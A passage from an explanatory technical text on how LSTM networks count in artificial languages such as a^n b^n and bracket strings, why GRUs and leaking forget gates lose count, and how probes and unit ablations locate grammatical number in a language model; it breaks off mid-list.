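When a network reads an artificial language, a researcher can calculate what it should store at every step. Nobody knows this exactly for a network reading *War and Peace*, so a researcher can only compare a plot of one of its units with a guess. In the simplest of these artificial languages, written aⁿbⁿ, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. To predict where a string ends, a network must track how many a's are still unmatched. A machine with a fixed number of states can do this only up to some limit, because it needs a separate state for each number of unmatched a's.

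### A counter built by hand

One LSTM unit is enough to hold the count. Let its forget and input gates stay at 1, and let the candidate be +1 on every a and −1 on every b. The upper update rule then reduces to

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + 1 on an a, and cₜ = cₜ₋₁ − 1 on a b

so the cell state is the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. For aaabbb it runs through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suitable weights are easy to choose. A constant of 10 in each gate's formula gives a gate value of 0.99995, and an input weight of 10 for a and −10 for b puts the candidate within a hundred-millionth of ±1. All the weights on the previous hidden states can be zero, so the unit counts without reading anything that the layer emits.

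When the output gate is 1, the unit emits tanh(c). The table gives this value for steps of 1 and two smaller step sizes.

| Count | h with steps of 1 | h with steps of 0.4 | h with steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.380 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.664 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.834 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.99991 | 0.964 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 1.00000 | 1.000 | 0.462 |

With steps of 1, the output jumps by 0.762 between counts of 0 and 1, but by less than 0.0001 between 5 and 6. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, every count from 10 upwards gives an output of exactly 1. The hidden state therefore shows whether the count is zero, positive or negative, but little about its size. This is enough for aⁿbⁿ, because the network only has to detect when the count returns to zero. The same ceiling becomes a practical problem when LSTMs are used to predict floods.

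Smaller steps delay the flattening, and the line-position unit in the *War and Peace* model presumably takes such steps. With steps of 0.01, the outputs for counts of 50 and 51 still differ by 0.008, but those for 0 and 1 differ by only 0.01, so a count of zero is much harder to detect.

The counter alone does not define the language, because abab also returns it to zero. A second unit has to record that a b has occurred so that the network can reject any later a.

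Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) generalize the construction in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*. They describe a machine with a few fixed states and k counters, each of which it can raise, lower, leave alone, reset or compare with zero, and show that an LSTM can imitate it by reserving k units as counters. The network can still compare a counter with zero after the output tanh, but it cannot reliably compare two counters with each other, because the tanh gives two large counts the same value. Peephole connections avoid this problem by bypassing the tanh.

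### Counters that training found

LSTMs also learn to count without anyone setting their weights by hand. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, Gers and Schmidhuber trained them on aⁿbⁿ and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which adds an equal number of c's. The second language is context-sensitive, and context-free grammars cannot generate it. As far as they knew, no recurrent network had learned a context-sensitive language before.

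*Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, a follow-up by Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, reports how well networks with two LSTM units and peepholes handled aⁿbⁿcⁿ strings longer than those in training. At every step, the network had to predict all the symbols that could come next and no others, and a single wrong prediction counted as rejecting the string. After training by gradient descent on strings with n from 1 to 10, ten networks handled n up to 28 on average and 52 at best. Training on n up to 40 was enough for every n up to 500, the largest value tested.

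They then replaced gradient descent with a Kalman filter, which uses all the information received so far to estimate the best weights. After training on n up to 10, one network handled every n up to 10,000. That result was far from typical, since at one setting of the method the networks handled n up to 434 on average and 2,743 at best. But it shows that two LSTM units can distinguish 8,888 c's from 8,889.

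Gers and colleagues found that the networks generally used two units as counters. One unit's cell state rose on each a and fell on each b, while the other's rose on each b and fell on each c. When a c arrived, the first unit closed its input gate and cleared its cell state. A unit that only stored the string's length would not count down or clear its cell state like this.

Weiss and colleagues trained larger networks, with ten units in one layer, and plotted their stored values. The LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100 generalised to n = 256, and the one trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with n up to 50 was reliable up to n = 100. They also tested strings whose runs differed in length by a few symbols, and the LSTMs classified 100% of these correctly for aⁿbⁿ and 98.6% for aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

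The plots show c for each LSTM unit. On 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, the count rises and then falls, although the network gets this string wrong. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, two units stand out as counters. Plots of h would have been much less informative, since large counts all look alike in h.

*Counting in Language with RNNs* (Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini, 2018) plots the two cell states of a two-unit LSTM with peepholes against each other on a string with n = 14. Each a lowers one cell state by about 0.4, and each b raises it by a step until it is back near zero and the network predicts the end. The first b also shifts the other cell state, which records the switch from a's to b's, a record the hand-built counter lacked.

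### Why a GRU loses count

The GRU, which emits the value it stores, did much worse. Weiss and colleagues trained one on the same strings, and from n = 39, well inside its training range, it also accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹. It correctly classified 87.0% of the test strings for aⁿbⁿ and 86.9% of those for aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

The GRU's difficulty comes from its update rule, which mixes the old value, at weight 1 − z, with the candidate, at weight z. If z is 0.1 and the candidate is +1 on each a and −1 on each b, the value after n a's is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The first a adds 0.1, the tenth adds 0.039 and the twentieth adds 0.014. After twenty a's the value is 0.878, and the first b lowers it by 0.188. Six b's bring it back almost exactly to zero, so this GRU would treat twenty a's and six b's as a match. To count correctly, it would have to adjust z and the candidate precisely to the current count at every step, which is much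 harder to learn than holding a gate fully open. Fun and colleagues saw these shrinking steps in the plot of their best GRU.

*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs and simple recurrent networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged, are exactly as powerful at finite precision as machines with a fixed number of states. Weiss and colleagues, however, class the ReLU networks with the LSTM as able to count without limit. The disagreement probably comes from different definitions of finite precision. A value stored in a fixed number of bits has finitely many settings in any network. An LSTM cell state in 32-bit arithmetic that rises in steps of 1, for example, gets stuck at 16,777,216, where adding 1 returns the same number. The LSTM's advantage over the GRU is best understood as practical, since its count can grow very large in equal steps and a GRU's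 can't.

One experiment suggests that the mixing rule isn't the whole explanation. Fun and colleagues gave the GRU separate input and forget gates, so it could add new content without erasing the old. This version did about as well as the ordinary GRU. They list the LSTM's output gate and the GRU's reset gate among the other differences that could matter, but did not test them separately.

### Several counters at once, and a task that counting cannot solve

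Brackets are more demanding than aⁿbⁿ because their depth can rise and fall any number of times, as in (()())(), while the count for aⁿbⁿ rises once and falls once. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, tested small LSTMs on balanced strings of one kind of bracket and on "shuffles", which interleave two or six kinds. In a shuffle, each kind has to balance separately, but the kinds may cross, so ([)] is allowed. Unlike the bracket language in the LSTMVis demonstration, these languages have no limit on depth.

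The networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and were tested on strings of 52 to 100. A network's score is the percentage of strings on which it made every prediction correctly. For each language, the table gives the median and range of scores for ten LSTMs and the median for ten GRUs.

| Language | LSTM units | LSTM median | LSTM range | GRU median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | 3 | 100 | 99.98 to 100 | 84.38 |
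| Shuffle of two kinds | 4 | 99.35 | 96.84 to 99.98 | 93.12 |
| Shuffle of six kinds | 8 | 98.14 | 82.92 to 99.72 | 85.14 |
| Two kinds, properly nested | 4 | 0.20 | 0 to 1.46 | 0.05 |

For the shuffle of six kinds of bracket, Suzgun and colleagues plotted the cell states of one LSTM beside the true depth of each kind. Six of its eight units each closely followed the depth of a different kind. Anyone can calculate these depths from the string, so the match is much stronger evidence of what the units store than a coloured plot of ordinary text. Some units in these experiments counted the length of the string instead.

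A network with a single unit also learned the language with one kind of bracket. This network has no other units that could hold the nesting depth, as a network trained on ordinary text might. The unit's output is just its cell state after squashing and gating, so the depth has to be in the cell state.

All the networks failed at proper nesting. After ([ the only closing bracket allowed next is ], and after [( it is ). Both strings contain one open bracket of each kind, so two perfect counters would hold the same values for both. The network also needs the order in which the brackets were opened. A computer program would keep that order in a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest item first.

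A single number can encode a stack, but an LSTM unit is badly suited to updating it. Weiss and colleagues mention a scheme that stores a symbol by dividing the number by 4 and adding 1/4, which exhausts 32-bit precision after roughly 15 symbols. A forget gate of 0.25 could do the division, but removing a symbol requires multiplying by 4, which the unit can't do by itself because a forget gate never exceeds 1.

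The LSTMs failed on nested strings even in training, where their median score was 35.82%. They had only four units, so these results alone do not show how larger LSTMs would do. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, by Sennhauser and Berwick, also used two kinds of bracket and found that the LSTM needed memory that grew exponentially with the length and depth of the string, far more than a stack would need. More units may therefore let an LSTM handle longer and deeper strings without learning the general rule.

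### Why trained counters drift

Suzgun and colleagues concluded from the 100% score on one kind of bracket that LSTMs can count without limit, but they had tested only strings of up to 100 symbols. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the experiment with ten one-unit LSTMs and added strings of 1,000 symbols. The networks again recognised practically every string of up to 100 symbols, but none of the 1,000-symbol strings. On average, their first wrong prediction came at about symbol 917.

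A forget gate slightly below 1 can explain such failures. At f = 0.999, a stored value keeps 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of its size after 1,000 steps. For a counter, the loss is more awkward than this figure suggests, because the earliest symbols lose the most. With steps of exactly 1 and a constant f, the cell state after n a's is

cₙ = 1 + f + f² + … + fⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

and after n b's it is

c₂ₙ = fⁿ × cₙ − cₙ = −(1 − fⁿ)² / (1 − f)

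which is zero only if f is 1. With f = 0.999 and n = 500, the count reaches 394 instead of 500. It returns to zero after about 332 b's and ends at −155. With f = 0.9999, it returns to zero after about 476 b's, still 24 too early.

While the loss is small, the final error is about n² × (1 − f), so doubling the length of the string quadruples it. A training string of 50 symbols has at most 25 opening brackets in a row. Keeping the error below 0.5 on such a string requires a forget gate within 0.0008 of 1. For 500 opening brackets, the gate has to be within 0.000002 of 1, and training on short strings does almost nothing to move it that close. The sigmoid also flattens near 1, which makes the error signal that could push the gate closer very weak.

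Unequal steps cause a different drift. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that rises by 0.99 and falls by 0.98. After 100 a's and 100 b's it stands at 1, so it needs one more b to get back to zero. Their LSTM made this mistake beyond n = 256, rejecting aⁿbⁿ and accepting aⁿbⁿ⁺¹.

El-Naggar and colleagues ran a test that helps to distinguish the two causes. They used strings of 2,000 symbols that alternated j opening brackets with j closing brackets, for ten values of j from 10 to 1,000. Unequal steps should produce the same total error for every j, since each string has 1,000 brackets of each kind. A leaking forget gate should cause more error when j is large, because it removes a fraction of the unit's stored value. The LSTMs did better with small j. With j = 500, most failed shortly before the brackets balanced, as they would if their counts had leaked away. A quick inspection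 also found few networks with any saturated gates.

Among 60 LSTMs saved at various stages of training, those with a lower validation loss tended to go longer before their first mistake, but the loss explained only about half of the variation. Training some networks for 100 rounds instead of 30 brought no further benefit. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) takes such results as a sign that recurrent networks generally do not reach the weights needed to count exactly.

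Two of the 20 two-unit peephole LSTMs that Fun and colleagues trained on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 10 were exceptions, still correct beyond n = 100,000, where testing stopped. The researchers tested each network repeatedly during training and kept its best result, which favors the networks more than choosing a version by its performance on short strings. Even so, a network whose forget gate leaks appreciably cannot get that far by luck. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input sum exceeds about 17. A peephole can help a forget gate reach 1 because it adds a multiple of the count to that sum. It is unclear whether this happened, since the published plots show cell states and not gates.

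Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018) found that how far LSTMs generalised on aⁿbⁿ and related languages also depended strongly on the training data and the size of the network. cybertronai's *anbn-anbncn*, an undated and unreviewed rerun of Gers and Schmidhuber's experiment with a modern training method, shows how much the random starting weights alone can matter. After training on n up to 10, three of five peephole LSTMs handled every aⁿbⁿ up to n = 100, the largest tested, and the weakest reached 65. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ the five reached between 18 and 29, close to the average of 28 that Gers and colleagues had obtained with gradient descent.

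More recent comparisons include tasks that require tracking only a few states. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) reports that LSTMs scored 100% on parity, which asks whether a symbol has occurred an odd or even number of times, while several kinds of transformer scored about 50%, no better than guessing. On cycle navigation, which requires following forward and backward moves around a ring, the LSTM scored 60.3% and a simple recurrent network 100%. An unbounded counter may hinder the LSTM in this task, because if a unit adds up all the moves, the network has to work out the position on the ring from an output that is nearly the same for all large totals.

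### The length of a translation

Most uses of language don't require exact counting over 1,000 symbols. With f = 0.999, a counter that goes up 25 times and then down 25 times ends only 0.6 from zero, so even a leaking unit could track the length of an ordinary sentence.

Counting could also be useful in translation. In an encoder-decoder model, one LSTM reads the source sentence, and a second starts from the first one's final state and writes the translation word by word. The second LSTM has to determine when to stop. As with aⁿbⁿ, a counter could help by going up for each source word and down for each translated word, though the steps would not have to be equal. If translations ran 10% longer than their sources, steps of 1 up and 0.91 down would bring the count to zero at about the right place.

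Shi, Knight and Yuret's *Why Neural Translations Are the Right Length* (2016) showed, according to Fun and colleagues, that an LSTM translating English into French on a full-scale benchmark task used its cell states to track length. Suzgun and colleagues compare the length-counting units in their networks trained on bracket languages with this result and with two later studies of translation models. The finding extends counting from artificial strings to a practical task in which counting was not the training objective.

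A cell state that tracks length may not determine where the translation stops, since other values also change steadily as a sentence proceeds. A researcher could test this by adding the equivalent of five words to the count halfway through. If the cell state does determine the stopping point, the translation should become about five words longer.

Keeping track of length also doesn't guarantee that a model will prefer a translation of the right length. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) examines why translation systems assign high probability to empty translations. A system multiplies the probabilities of the words in a translation, so a long translation accumulates many factors below 1, while an empty one needs only the end marker. Label smoothing, a training technique that discourages complete confidence in any word, lowers each of those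 factors further. The systems also use the same end marker for sentences of every length, and because that marker is so frequent in training, it keeps some probability even at the start of a translation.

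## Reading grammatical number from gates, cells and hidden states

In ordinary English, as in bracket languages, a researcher can sometimes work out what the network has to remember. A present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, so a network that predicts the verb has to store whether the subject was singular or plural. This takes much less information than a count of brackets, but the network may have to keep it while it reads other nouns. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, give the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although the singular "cabinet" is closer to it. Researchers use the term "attractor" for a noun like "cabinet" that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

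### The agreement test and the network

To test a language model, a researcher feeds it the sentence up to the verb and compares the probabilities it gives to "is" and "are". The model passes if the correct form gets the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

Linzen and colleagues first trained a small LSTM directly to predict the verb's number. It was wrong only 0.83% of the time, but most sentences are easy because the subject is next to the verb or the nearest noun happens to have the right number. The error rate was about 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and 17.6% with four attractors. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network does not learn enough about agreement from predicting words.

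Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) challenged this conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTMs to predict the next word on 90 million words of Wikipedia text per language, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The English network that other researchers later examined has two layers of 650 units. On the test sentences of Linzen and colleagues, a network of this kind performed almost as well as the one trained explicitly on grammatical number.

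Gulordava and colleagues also built a harder test from 41 English sentences in which at least three words separate the two that must agree. In some, a clause separates the subject from its verb. In others, the second of two joined verbs has to match the first. They made nine nonsense variants of each sentence by replacing every content word with a random one of the same grammatical form, so the network cannot use meaning to choose the verb form in these variants. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

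Their five best English LSTMs averaged 81.0% on the original sentences and 74.1% on the nonsense ones. LSTMs that could see only five words at a time scored 70.2% and 58.2%, so some of the full networks' accuracy came from information further back in the sentence. English was the hardest of the four languages tested, partly because many English words can be either a noun or a verb. In Italian, the LSTMs scored 92.1% and 85.5%, not far below human volunteers' 94.5% and 88.4%.

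These results do not extend to every language. In Basque, a verb agrees with its objects as well as its subject, and word order is fairly free. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, trained an LSTM to predict the number of the subject and objects from the rest of the sentence. It reached only 87.1% for the subjects of verbs that take an object, even though the test was not limited to difficult sentences.

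Transformers have since done better on most tests of this kind. In *diagNNose*, Jumelet (2020) tested the English LSTM and three transformers on sentences such as "The athlete beside the tables approves". With a singular subject and a plural attractor, the LSTM scored 87.2% and the transformer BERT 93.3%. The LSTM is therefore interesting mainly for how it carries number, which a researcher can trace word by word.

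### Ten probes for one property

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, looked for where Gulordava's English network stores the subject's grammatical number. They ran the network on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with exactly five words between subject and verb. At every word, they recorded the hidden state h, the cell state c and the forget, input and output gates f, i and o in both layers. This gave ten sets of values, each with 650 numbers per word. For each set, they trained a separate probe to predict whether the sentence's main verb was singular or plural.

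They then applied the probes to new sentences, separating those where the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one from those where it did the reverse. The table gives each probe's accuracy, averaged over words and several test sets; guessing would give 0.50.

| Values read | First layer, network right | First layer, network wrong | Second layer, network right | Second layer, network wrong |
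|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state h | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Cell state c | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate f | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate i | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate o | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The probes did much better on the second layer than on the first, and much better when the network chose the right verb. They did barely better on the stored value c than on the emitted value h. Each test set had only about 50 to 100 sentences, so a difference of 0.01 between c and h means little.

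These averages combine easy and hard positions in the sentence. Accuracy was highest at, or just after, the subject and the verb. At the verb, the network has just read a singular or plural word, so the probe only has to recognise that word. The words between the subject and the verb are a better test of memory, and there the second-layer c and h gave the steadiest accuracy.

The gates can carry information about grammatical number because the network calculates them from the current input and the previous hidden state. In the second layer, the current input is the first layer's output. Any information about number in these values can also appear in the gates, so finding number in a forget gate with a probe doesn't show that the network uses that gate to handle singular and plural subjects differently.

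### Why the emitted value did nearly as well

The output gate can change the size of h almost fiftyfold while c stays the same, but h always keeps the sign of c. A probe on h therefore need not do clearly worse than a probe on c. If a unit stores a positive value after a singular subject and a negative one after a plural subject, a cut-off at zero on h separates the two at any gate setting.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the units' values. If several units encode grammatical number in their sign, each contributes a term with the right sign, however open its output gate is, so the sum of these terms also has the right sign. The output gates change only how far that sum is from zero. Variation from other units can still cause errors when the terms that encode number are small.

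Number would be harder to read from h with a probe if a unit stored it in the size of c. Suppose c is 0.4 for singular and 1.2 for plural. A cut-off of 0.8 on c always separates the two. But with the output gate at 0.95 the singular value produces an h of 0.36, and with the gate at 0.3 the plural value produces an h of 0.25. The order is reversed, so no single cut-off on h works for all gate settings.

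The network would produce the near tie between h and c if it stored number mostly in the signs of its units' values. The tie could also arise if the output gates of the relevant units vary little, and Giulianelli and colleagues did not distinguish these explanations. They also trained probes on one set of values and applied them to another, using the fourth word after the subject, and found that the second layer's h and c represent number in similar ways. Matching signs would produce this result, because a probe weight that suits a unit's c would also suit its h.

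The tie also applies only to whole layers, so an individual unit can still store number without emitting much of it. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found that units 776 and 988 of this network are largely responsible for tracking number over long distances. A probe that combines 650 values can't show this, because it can get the same answer whether a few units encode number strongly or many encode it weakly.

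### An encoding that changes along the sentence

Giulianelli and colleagues next asked whether the network represents number in the same way throughout a sentence. They used sentences with an attractor three words after the subject and the verb six words after the subject. For each word position, they trained a probe on the second layer's cell state and then tested it at all the other positions. If the representation never changed, a probe trained at the subject would work equally well three words later.

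Probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly at other positions, while those trained on the words in between worked about equally well at each other's positions. The probe trained on the word right after the attractor worked best overall. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the network uses at least two encodings, a short-lived one around the subject and a steadier one that lasts until the verb.

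Since these probes read c, output gates opening and closing can't explain the difference. The stored values must change. For example, some units may respond to a plural noun and then lose that information as their forget gate values fall, while others keep it. However, the steadier encoding may already be present at the subject. Many units may encode number right after a plural noun, so a probe trained there may rely on units that soon lose it and give little weight to those that keep it.

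In sentences that the network got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the following word, before the network had read the attractor. This suggests that many agreement errors start with a poor record of the subject, which the attractor can then easily replace. The experiment does not identify the cause, but the subject may be a rare noun or a word that could also be a verb.

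After the attractor, probe accuracy in these sentences fell below 50%. Giulianelli and colleagues take this to mean that the cell state no longer contains any information about number. But if it contained none, the probe should be right about half the time. If a probe is wrong 70% of the time, for example, reversing its answers would make it right 70% of the time, so its input must carry some information about number. Unless the result is due to the small samples, the cell state more likely now holds the attractor's number.

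### Correcting the record at the subject

If errors occur because the network records number poorly at the subject, improving that record should prevent some of them. Giulianelli and colleagues tested this by changing h and c while the network read the sentences in Gulordava's test. They paused it after the subject and used four probes, one for h and one for c in each of the two layers, to predict the verb's number. They then adjusted the 650 values in each h and c so that the probe's prediction moved slightly towards the correct number, and let the network read on without further changes.

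The size of the shift depended on the probe's error. For a logistic probe, which outputs a probability p, the usual form of the rule is

new values = old values + 0.5 × (y − p) × w

where w is the list of probe weights and y is the correct answer, 1 for plural and 0 for singular. If the subject is plural and the probe gives plural a probability of 0.3, the values move by 0.35 times the weights. If the probe already gives 0.95, they move by only 0.025 times the weights. The procedure therefore makes large corrections where the record is poor and hardly touches it where it is good.

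With the correction, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The uncorrected accuracies are slightly lower than those of Gulordava and colleagues, who averaged over five networks. In a sentence beginning "An official estimate issued in 2003", the uncorrected network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With the correction, it gave "suggests" about twice the probability of "suggest", while its predictions for the words before the verb hardly changed.

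The effect of the correction lasted for the rest of the sentence. Probes at later words identified the correct number more often, and in some cases the improvement grew as the sentence went on. The same was true of probes on the gates, which had not been edited. The edited h enters every gate in its layer at the next word. The edited c changes what the units emit at that word, which reaches the gates one word after that.

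Giulianelli and colleagues changed h and c together, so their experiment does not show which change produced the correction. Editing each separately would have shown this. An edit to h lasts for one step, apart from its indirect effects, while an edit to c lasts for as long as the forget gate keeps it, so c probably carried most of the correction across the several words before the verb.

The gains are also small when counted in sentences. Accuracy on the 41 original sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, or from 32 correct to 35, a net gain of three. If only three answers changed, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, all three would be improvements one time in eight. The net gain of 18 on the 369 nonsense sentences is better evidence, although those sentences are not independent, because each group of nine has the same structure.

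### Information that a network contains but may not use

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) argued for diagnostic classifiers in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, a study of networks that solve written sums. They took high probe accuracy as a sign that the network computes the property the probe tests for. They used a simple linear probe so that it would read out information already in the network instead of computing it itself.

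A linear probe can find information that the network does not need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose subjects a parser had labelled singular. Subject number was the same throughout, so it could not help with the task. Yet probes on the hidden states could tell singular from plural subjects in new sentences about 79% of the time, roughly as well as probes on networks trained with both kinds of subject.

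Much of that information came from the word vectors, the lists of values that represent words at the input, which the researchers had taken from an earlier model. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy for subject number was 4 to 9 points lower. Gulordava's network, unlike these, needs grammatical number, at least to predict verbs. But a probe could detect a different record of number from the one the network uses.

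A probe that can recognise individual nouns in the network's values can also memorise that "keys" is plural and "cabinet" singular, even if the network has no general representation of number. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

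Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with probes for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the one with the hidden layer could have got most of its score by memorising words.

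Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes, but it can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's values cannot themselves contain the random labels. If the values make each word easy to identify, they also make its random label easy to learn.

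Giulianelli and colleagues, who published a year before Hewitt and Liang, reported no control task, but they divided the test sentences by whether the network chose the right verb, which provides a partial substitute. A probe that had only memorised which nouns are plural should be about equally accurate on both groups, provided that the nouns are equally familiar. Instead, accuracy on the second layer's cell state was 0.91 when the network chose the right verb and 0.65 when it chose the wrong one. The information the probe extracts therefore seems related to what the network uses, although the sentences the network got wrong may also contain harder nouns.

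### How far the correction answers the objection

A control task checks whether the probe has learned the task itself, but it does not show whether the network uses what the probe finds. The correction at the subject tests this more directly. It supplied the right answer, so the higher accuracy does not mean that the network became better at grammar. But it supplied that answer only as a shift along the probe's weights, which could affect the verb only if the network responded to such a shift. Researchers later used the same combination of probes and edits on a game-playing network.

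Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that probes can detect features the LSTM uses. Their experiment supports this, but it needed two more checks. One is to shift the values by the same amount in a random direction, to see whether any disturbance of that size changes as many answers. The other is to shift them towards the wrong grammatical number, which should lower accuracy. Even with both checks, part of what the probe detects could be irrelevant to the network, because shifting along all the probe's weights can work when only some of them matter.

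Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, ran a complementary test by removing information about number from BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a missing verb. They trained a linear probe to find a direction that encodes number, deleted that direction from BERT's internal values, and repeated this until no linear probe could detect number. Doing this to the subject noun in the earlier layers made BERT choose the wrong verb form more often. Deleting the verbs' number directions from the noun's values did no harm, so the extra errors were not just due to general damage.

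That result also shows why a probe that works in one place may not work in another. BERT represents number differently in nouns and verbs, and the LSTM appears to represent it differently at the subject and in the words that follow. To repeat the deletion in an LSTM, a researcher would also have to choose between c and h. Deleting number from h at a single word would leave it in c, and the units could emit it again at the next word.

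In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) trace how grammatical number passes through an LSTM by breaking down the subject's influence on the verb into paths through individual gates and units. They argue that this gives a finer and more complete picture than probes or ablation.

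## Two units that carry grammatical number across a sentence

The probes of Giulianelli and colleagues did not show how many units carry the subject's number to the verb. Lakretz and colleagues investigated this by removing units one at a time from the same English network. If many units store the subject's number, removing any one should have little effect, but if only a few do, removing one of those should reduce the network's accuracy to near chance.

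### Removing one unit at a time

The network has 1,300 units, numbered 1 to 650 in the first layer and 651 to 1,300 in the second. Lakretz and colleagues removed one unit at a time and tested the network on sentences built from seven patterns. The simplest is "the boy greets the guy". Three more put adverbs between the subject and the verb, and the other three insert "near Pat", "near the car" or "near the car kindly" there. They filled the patterns with words chosen at random from short lists, such as 20 nouns and 15 verbs. Most patterns had a singular and a plural version, but the two with "near the car" had all four combinations of singular and plural for the subject and the inserted noun. Each condition had 600 sentences. The researchers also used the natural sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected.

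Two units, 776 and 988, stood out, both in the second layer. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
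| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| Natural sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Ablating unit 988 lowered accuracy only when the subject was singular, and ablating unit 776 only when it was plural, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the singular and the plural unit. Ablating any other unit did not consistently bring accuracy near chance on the sentences with attractors. When the subject was next to the verb, or only one or two adverbs came between them, no single ablation lowered accuracy by as much as 10 points.

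With 600 sentences per condition, chance variation is about two points, so chance doesn't explain the large drops. But removing one unit at a time can miss units that substitute for each other, and testing every pair would have taken 844,350 ablations instead of 1,300. The search therefore found the units that the rest of the network can't replace, and other units may also carry number over long distances.

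### What the ablation removed

Lakretz and colleagues describe an ablation as fixing a unit's activation to zero, where "activation" could mean the stored value c or the emitted value h. In practice, they set every weight into and out of the unit to zero. Without outgoing weights, the unit sends nothing to the other units or the output layer, which affects the rest of the network in the same way as setting its h to zero at every word.

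Clearing c after every update would have had the same effect. A permanent ablation of either kind shows that the network depends on the unit's signal, but not that the unit itself stores the number, since other units could store it and write it into unit 988 again at each word.

Shorter ablations could distinguish between these possibilities. A researcher could clear the c of unit 988 once, right after "near" in "the boy near the cars greets". Accuracy should fall about as far as with a permanent ablation if the memory lies in that cell state, but recover if other units keep rewriting the number. The researcher could instead set h to zero at "near" and the following "the", but not at "cars". This should have little effect on accuracy if the network uses the signal only to predict the verb. Lakretz and colleagues report neither test, and their evidence that the units store number comes from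 plots of the gates and cell states.

Zero can also represent a grammatical number in these units. Unit 988 stores a negative number after a singular subject and should stay near zero after a plural one. Setting its h to zero therefore imitates a plural subject, which would explain why the ablation harms only sentences with singular subjects. Lu and colleagues found that both units influence the verb whether the subject is singular or plural. They similarly suggest that the ablations gave a different result because zero isn't a neutral value for the network.

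### From "boy" to "greets"

To carry the number of "boy" past "cars", a unit has to write at the right word, hold what it wrote, and emit it in time for the verb. Lakretz and colleagues set out an ideal solution in five steps for the singular unit:

1. At the subject, the candidate g takes different values for singular and plural nouns.
2. The input gate i opens at the subject only if it is singular, then stays shut until the verb, so that no later noun can overwrite the record.
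3. The forget gate f drops to 0 at the subject, which clears old content, and then stays at 1.
4. The cell state c therefore stays constant from the subject to the verb.
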